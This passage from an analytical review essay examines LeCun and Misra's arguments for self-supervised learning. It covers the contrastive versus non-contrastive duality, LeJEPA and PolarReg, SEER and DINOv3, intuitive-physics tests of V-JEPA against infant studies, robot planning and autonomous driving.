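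The essay's contrastive category is also unusually broad, since it includes BERT and generative adversarial networks (GANs). LeCun and Misra treat BERT as a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted input. They take a text's energy to be the difference between the text and the network's restored version of it. The network returns an intact text unchanged, which gives it low energy, but turns a corrupted text back into the original, which gives the corrupted text high energy. Corrupted texts therefore act as the incompatible examples. A simpler justification, which they don't give, is that the softmax lowers the probability of every other word when that of "lion" rises, so each blank contrasts the right word with all the wrong ones.

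In a GAN, the network that distinguishes real images from generated ones outputs the energy. Training lowers the energy for real images and raises it for generated ones, which are the incompatible examples.

Both classifications make sense, but they weaken the objection to contrastive methods. BERT was one of the essay's best examples of successful self-supervised learning, and masked autoencoders, which later worked well on images, are denoising autoencoders too. The objection therefore applies at most to methods like SimCLR that compare whole images with each other.

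### The duality result

Even for SimCLR, the objection looks doubtful after Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, which LeCun also co-wrote. They put the embeddings of a batch in a table with one column per image and one row per component. The contrastive penalty, L_c, is the sum of the squared dot products between different columns, so it is low when the images have dissimilar embeddings. The non-contrastive penalty, L_nc, does the same for rows, so it is low when the components are unrelated. Each sum counts every pair twice. They prove that:

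L_nc + Σ (row length)⁴ = L_c + Σ (column length)⁴

For example, suppose a collapsed network gives two images the same embedding, (1, 0). The columns are identical and their dot product is 1, so L_c is 2. The rows are (1, 1) and (0, 0) and their dot product is 0, so L_nc is 0. The fourth powers of the lengths add up to 4 for the rows and 2 for the columns, so both sides equal 4 (0 + 4 and 2 + 2). L_nc alone does not penalize this collapse. Preventing it takes an additional rule that every row must have a certain length, which would forbid the row of zeros.

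If a method fixes the lengths of both rows and columns, L_c and L_nc differ only by a constant, so minimising one also minimises the other. In practice most methods fix only one of the two, but Garrido and colleagues show that the difference between the penalties is still bounded. The theorem covers Barlow Twins and VICReg, a similar method, along with some contrastive methods. SimCLR doesn't quite fit because it doesn't square the similarities, though a version using their absolute values was just as accurate. The links to BYOL, SimSiam and SwAV are only informal.

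SimCLR's originally reported accuracy after 100 passes through ImageNet was 64.7 percent, lower than VICReg's, although the two methods should be about equally accurate if their penalties are nearly equivalent. Garrido and colleagues raised SimCLR's accuracy to 68.6 percent, matching VICReg, by giving it the same larger projector (extra layers used only during training) and tuning its temperature and learning rate. They also found that popular implementations of SimCLR contained an error that made the training updates too small when several processors shared the work. After 1,000 passes, SimCLR still trailed slightly, at 72.6 percent against 73.3, which they attribute mostly to lacking the resources for tuning.

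This weakens the essay's argument. By making the components uncorrelated, Barlow Twins also pushes apart the images in the batch, and like SimCLR it uses only the images in that batch. If no batch can cover all the ways in which images differ, that is as much a problem for Barlow Twins as for SimCLR.

### LeJEPA

LeCun kept looking for a cleaner way to prevent collapse. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) complain that existing methods rely on tricks that people don't fully understand, such as slowly changing networks and fixed targets. They start instead by asking how embeddings should be distributed if nobody knows what tasks they will be used for.

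Balestriero and LeCun's answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with a bell-curve shape and the same spread in every direction. If one direction has much less spread than the others, a simple classifier will do worse on any task that depends on that direction. They prove that, for several kinds of simple classifier, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the worst-case error across possible tasks.

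The LeJEPA loss combines agreement between views with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian. At each training step, SIGReg picks a few hundred random directions and projects every embedding onto each of them, giving one number per image and direction. It then measures how far the numbers for each direction are from a standard bell curve, and averages the results. If the projections in every direction follow a standard bell curve, the embeddings must form an isotropic Gaussian. A collapsed network gets a large penalty because its numbers for each direction are all the same.

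A very large network trained this way reached 79 percent on ImageNet with frozen features. LeJEPA can also learn from small, specialised collections. After pretraining on galaxy photographs, one network scored 31.1 percent with a single labelled example per class. A small version of DINOv3, a general model trained much more heavily, scored 30.2 percent.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg often fails to detect embeddings that vary in fewer dimensions than they have components. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings that had 64 components but varied in only 48 dimensions, and every batch passed SIGReg. When the embeddings varied in only 32 dimensions, 90 percent of the batches still passed. Using more random directions didn't help, but using larger batches did.

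They also argue that an isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target. It makes an embedding's length independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's other loss term tends to shorten the embeddings of ambiguous images, such as one of a partly hidden ferret. Their replacement, PolarReg, controls lengths and angles separately and lets them depend on each other. With the same network and 100 passes through ImageNet, PolarReg scored 77.2 percent and LeJEPA scored 75.6.

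PolarReg brings back comparisons between images. It adjusts the angles between the embeddings of every pair of images in a batch towards the distribution that Garrido and colleagues derived for SimCLR with unlimited incompatible examples. PolarReg therefore has much the same goal as a contrastive method, and it is one of the better ways to regularise a joint embedding more than five years after the essay.

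Neither LeJEPA nor PolarReg has proved more accurate than methods that use the older tricks. In Das and Chaudhari's comparison, PolarReg's best score was 78.8 percent, while iBOT, which uses such tricks, reached 79.8 percent with a network less than a third of the size. LeJEPA's main advantage is simplicity, but this is limited because its accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet varied by up to 7.7 points depending on the weight given to SIGReg.

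### SEER

All these methods learned from ImageNet, whose photos people had selected to show particular things. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) tested whether SwAV would work without that selection. They trained SEER, a convolutional network with 1.3 billion parameters, on a billion random public Instagram images from outside the EU, without filtering the images or removing duplicates.

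SEER reached 84.2 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. The best earlier self-supervised model, SimCLRv2, scored 83.1 percent with about 800 million parameters and pretraining only on ImageNet, so SEER gained 1.1 points from a larger network and about 800 times as many images. A model trained to predict Instagram hashtags did better than both, at 85.4 percent. Its developers had chosen hashtags that matched ImageNet's categories, which gave it something close to labels.

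Comparing SEER's method with hashtag training is more informative on a smaller network that both used. After fine-tuning, hashtag training gave 82.6 percent, SEER's method 81.6, and training from scratch 79.6. With frozen features, hashtag training gave 81.6 percent and SEER's method only about 65. Goyal and colleagues reply that this isn't surprising, because the hashtags, unlike random photos, matched the test categories. That is fair, and frozen SEER features did well on other collections. They scored 61.9 percent at recognising types of places, against 56.0 for the same network trained on ImageNet labels. Still, much of SEER's headline score depended on the labels used in fine-tuning.

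Fine-tuned on 10 percent of ImageNet, SEER scored 77.9 percent and SimCLRv2 80.1. With 1 percent, about 13,000 images, the gap was much larger, at 60.5 against 74.9. SimCLRv2 had the advantage of having already trained on all the ImageNet images without their labels, while SEER trained on only the 1 or 10 percent used for fine-tuning. But SEER had a larger network and a billion other images. The disappointing 1 percent result is the most relevant to the essay's claim that background knowledge makes new tasks quick to learn.

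Goyal and colleagues also found that a few tens of millions of different images were enough for good performance when they kept the amount of training fixed.

### SEER's successors and curated data

This may have been because the network was too small to learn from a billion images. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a SEER model with 10 billion parameters, again on random Instagram photos. It reached 85.8 percent after fine-tuning and 79.8 percent with frozen features. But DINO, a self-supervised method related to BYOL, reached 80.1 percent with frozen features using a network of 85 million parameters trained only on ImageNet images.

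Pretraining on random photos helped more on tests that differ from ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the larger SEER scored 60.2 percent after fine-tuning on ImageNet, while the best model pretrained on ImageNet alone scored 50.7 percent. Of these tests, ObjectNet is the closest to the essay's example of a cow on a beach. The larger SEER was also better at recognising household objects from around the world, and its relative gain over a supervised model was greatest for low-income homes.

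Meta's later models are trained on selected images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues (2025) name careful data preparation as part of their approach. They started with about 17 billion public Instagram images, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), and their final training set had 1.689 billion, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). They therefore kept about one image in ten, and used those images to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

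DINOv3 trains one network to match the output of another, as BYOL does. In long training runs, the features describing individual parts of an image can get worse. To limit this, DINOv3 adds a technique called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between those parts close to what they were in an earlier version of the model. Siméoni and colleagues report that, without fine-tuning, DINOv3 outperforms specialised systems in a wide range of settings, and that on various tasks its features are much better than those of earlier models, including models that learned from weak labels such as captions.

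DINOv3's results strongly support LeCun and Misra's prediction that self-supervised learning would succeed in vision, but they support SEER's premise that any random images will do less strongly. DINOv3 differs from SEER in its method and network as well as its data, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the images.

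## Whether common sense can be learned by watching

LeCun and Misra base their argument about common sense on a comparison with babies. If babies learn how the world works largely by observation, and this knowledge makes new tasks quick to learn, then a machine might acquire the same knowledge through predictive training.

LeCun and Misra suppose that common sense forms the bulk of intelligence. Nobody knows how to test that, but researchers have tested whether babies learn by watching and whether machines can.

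The Meta AI essay allows for learning by acting, but only "later in life". LeCun again put observation ahead of interaction in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), where the proposed machine learns "largely by passive observation, and less often by interaction". The dispute is therefore mostly about how much a learner can gain from watching before it needs to act.

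### The cake comparison

LeCun's main supporting argument is that observation carries far more information than labels or rewards. He illustrates this with his cake analogy, which he first presented in 2016 and updated in 2019, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). The slides for the NeurIPS tutorial *Deep Unsupervised Learning* make the same argument with ImageNet, whose 1.28 million training images each have one of 1,000 labels. A label carries at most about 10 bits, so together the labels carry at most about 13 million bits. The uncompressed images contain about 500 billion bits, even at a low resolution of 128 by 128 pixels.

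Lecture slides from NYU apply the argument to the brain. The visual system has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so learning all the connections would take about 10⁵ bits per second, far more than a parent supplies by occasionally saying "that's a dog."

These figures are good evidence that labels can't supply most of what a brain learns, but weaker evidence that it learns by passive watching. Many of the bits in an image describe noise or texture, and evolution may have set much of the brain's general wiring in advance. A child also gets a lot of unlabelled information from picking up a cup, some of it about the effects of her own actions.

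### Infants and kittens

Psychologists often study what infants know by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, and timing how long they look at each. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman found that five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through the space occupied by a hidden box. Babies that age can't crawl and have only just begun to reach for things, so handling objects probably wasn't the main way they learned that solid things can't pass through each other.

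Infants may not learn common sense by watching. Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis is that humans have innate or early-developing systems for reasoning about objects, space, number and other agents. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) lists chicks among the animals that show a basic grasp of objects, and a newly hatched chick has had little time to learn from observation. The evidence on gravity fits learning better. In a 1992 study, Kim and Spelke found that seven-month-olds noticed when a ball sped up or slowed down in the wrong direction on a slope, but five-month-olds did not.

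A classic experiment with kittens suggests that watching alone is not enough to learn some things. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk around, and its movements carried the other kitten, which sat in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The active kittens learned to stretch out their paws when approaching a surface and to avoid an apparent drop, but the passive ones did not.

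This is strong evidence that kittens need to move to learn how to use their sight. It is weaker evidence against LeCun and Misra's view, because Held and Hein didn't test whether the passive kittens understood objects. The passive kittens also began placing their paws normally after two days of moving freely in the light. LeCun proposes roughly the same for machines: a lot of watching, then a short period of action.

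### Video models and impossible events

Garrido and colleagues, who include LeCun, adapted the infant test for V-JEPA, the video counterpart of I-JEPA. The model predicts the embeddings of upcoming frames, and the researchers measure how far its predictions are from the embeddings of the real frames. They call this error "surprise". V-JEPA passes a trial if its surprise is higher for the impossible video than for a matched possible one, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

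V-JEPA scored 98 percent on the IntPhys test, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were asked to pick out the impossible video. The models differed in their training data as well as in what they predicted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting embeddings.

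Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to acquire intuitive physics. This is reasonable for machines, but it doesn't tell us how infants do it. A V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of video scored above 70 percent on every property the team considered. A five-month-old has been awake for much longer than 128 hours, but the model went through the same video about 2,000 times.

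V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist, but it scored near chance on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to interact with objects itself.

There is also some doubt about what the 98 percent measures. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* reports a test with altered videos in which V-JEPA's surprise on IntPhys rose for mirror images, which are just as possible as the originals, but not for videos turned upside down or played backwards. On GRASP, the model showed the opposite pattern, which is the correct one.

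*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,416 videos in realistic settings. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may contain a brick obstacle. The ball should change course if the obstacle is there and roll straight on if it isn't. Each outcome is possible in one case and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by preferring one kind of motion. The table gives the results in percent.

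| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Cosmos | A compressed version of the video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| V-JEPA | Embeddings | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Embeddings | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | | 96.4 |

V-JEPA's score fell from nearly perfect to near chance. The model scores are also on the high side because Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run. Cosmos, a video generator, did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys, so a model could do well there without predicting learned embeddings.

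Later work questions whether surprise is a good measure. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, animated a falling ball that either stopped at the height of a platform or kept falling. Falling through is impossible if the platform is solid, and stopping is impossible if the platform has a gap where the ball falls. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so it was right only about the gap. Its error seems to have depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was possible.

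A model might still contain knowledge that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's frozen features, and it separated possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9 percent accuracy. With features from VideoMAE2, which reconstructs pixels, the classifier did no better than chance. But other generators seem to have learned about as much physics as encoders have. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that features from video diffusion models did about as well as those from encoders such as V-JEPA 2, at roughly 55 to 68 percent.

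### Video from children's head cameras

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on what young children actually see, using 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three of them. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54 percent, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52 percent in their version of the test. These scores are all too close to chance to show which kind of video is best, but a vast increase in video didn't solve the problem.

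*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) used a larger collection of children's recordings, about 868 hours, and also checked whether the model's error rose at the place where something impossible happened. For an early version of the model, the error at that place and the error over the whole scene gave different answers on 28.7 percent of 150 pairs of videos. The whole-scene error gave the right answer on 66 pairs and the error at the relevant place on 71, both below the 75 expected from guessing. With more training, the two measures agreed much more often, but accuracy improved only modestly.

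Neither experiment fairly reproduces infancy. Children see far more than a few hundred hours, and unlike these models, they feel and control their own movements. Su and colleagues suspect that the lack of data about actions is an important limitation.

### Adding actions

The best evidence for LeCun's order of learning comes from robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. This training used no rewards or task labels, though people had operated the arm by remote control to collect the data.

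The system plans its movements much as LeWorldModel does, by searching for those that should bring it closest to a picture of the goal. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with 10 trials per task in each lab. It always reached a target position. It picked up a cup 65 percent of the time and a box 25 percent. It picked up the cup and put it somewhere else 80 percent of the time, and did the same with the box 65 percent of the time. Octo, a robot model that learns to imitate recorded actions, succeeded 15 and 10 percent of the time on that last task. A version of Cosmos trained to predict the effects of actions was compared with the system in only one lab, where it failed every trial of the same task. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for the system.

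That is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, and it supports the idea that a machine can learn a lot by watching and then need relatively little practice. But Cosmos had also trained on a huge amount of video, so watching alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also helped the system by trying different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, and by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps for the harder tasks. Without those pictures, it would have had to plan further ahead, which they acknowledge is still difficult.

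### When a JEPA can recover the state of the world

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, approach the question mathematically. Suppose that a few hidden variables, z, such as the angles of a robot's joints, determine what a camera sees. A network never observes z and has to work it out from the images. Klindt and colleagues assume that the variables are independent of each other, that their overall distribution stays the same over time, and that random noise adds to each one's changes. For their main theorem, they also assume that the variables have a Gaussian distribution and change like this:

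z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here z′ is the next state, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state carries over. LeJEPA trains a network to give successive states similar embeddings, while its regularizer keeps the overall distribution of embeddings an isotropic Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best possible embedding is then a rotation or reflection of z, so a linear formula can recover the hidden variables from it.

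The proof works because distorting a variable makes it harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, each variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. The quadratic part of a distorted embedding has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, and the cubic part about 0.73. Any distortion therefore makes successive embeddings less alike, which the training penalises.

They also prove that, among worlds that satisfy their three general assumptions, only Gaussian ones guarantee this linear recovery. In any other such world, the embedding with the lowest loss may be a distorted version of the variables. The variables might still be recoverable in a distorted form or with a different method. Klindt and colleagues also show that small departures from the ideal embedding cause only small errors, but that result assumes a Gaussian world.

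The Gaussian assumption matters in practice. In a simulated arm with two joints, a linear formula recovered 95 percent of the variation in the joint angles when the training data came from Gaussian random movements. When the data came from an agent pursuing goals, the formula never recovered more than 50 percent. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something close to random exploration. But a system that learns from ordinary video can't choose what it sees, and most people in videos are pursuing goals. The theorem also covers only the state of the world, so a machine would still have to learn what its actions do.

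### Whether text can teach it

Language models are the main challenge to the idea that common sense comes from watching. In his January 2022 interview with Fridman, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table that moves when somebody pushes the table. He thought no text explained this, so even a far larger language model would never learn it. Within little more than a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday situation, on which people score about 95.6 percent. Some of that score may come from test questions in the training data, but it would be hard to argue now that text contains little common sense.

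The success of language models partly supports LeCun and Misra, because it is evidence that prediction can build a form of common sense. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, which is self-supervised learning, and the essay's own example of acquiring background knowledge was a sentence about the savanna. But their success is also evidence against the view that a machine must learn common sense by watching.

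Language models look weaker when they have to judge what they see. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that take video and text. All scored between 48 and 50 percent on IntPhys 2 when asked directly, and giving them descriptions of similar events and the relevant physical rules raised the best score to only 54 percent. The models were fairly small and received one frame per second, so they may have missed some violations, and the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical answers about physical events in videos and found that the models often sounded plausible but relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video.

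LeCun thinks this kind of failure is fundamental. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told a Paris audience in July 2026 that language models are useful and handle symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence. He had left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round.

LeCun's argument is again about the amount of information. In his talks, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

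One reply is that a byte of video contains less useful information than a byte of text, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while people write down mostly what they think is worth saying. Another is that people born blind acquire common sense without visual data. But they do have touch, hearing and their own movements, so their example is better evidence against the importance of vision than against LeCun's view that text is not enough.

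So far, LeCun's alternative hasn't clearly done better on physical understanding either. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 scored only about two points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both were far behind people. The two approaches can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and got the best results yet for a model of its size on several video question-answering tests.

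### Learning to drive

LeCun and Misra wrote in 2021 that fully autonomous driving "still eludes our best AI systems". The claim was already slightly too strong, since Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By July 2025 its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and it has since expanded to more cities.

But Waymo's cars needed far more than 20 hours of practice. The company used millions of miles of recorded driving and billions of miles in simulation, along with detailed maps and sensors that measure distance directly. So the essay's point about how quickly people learn still holds, even though machines can now drive.

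The 20-hour figure is somewhat misleading, though. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours before the first lesson, and has spent much of that time walking, cycling and getting out of the way of things. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than ten times as many hours of video, but had no body to move. The teenager's head start is good evidence that background knowledge matters, but it can't show how much of that knowledge came from watching.

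Waymo has also begun to use general video pretraining. In February 2026 it announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model. The simulator can generate situations Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered. This is closer to what LeCun and Misra had in mind, but Waymo uses the pretrained model to give its cars more practice, whereas they hoped background knowledge would let a machine manage with less practice.
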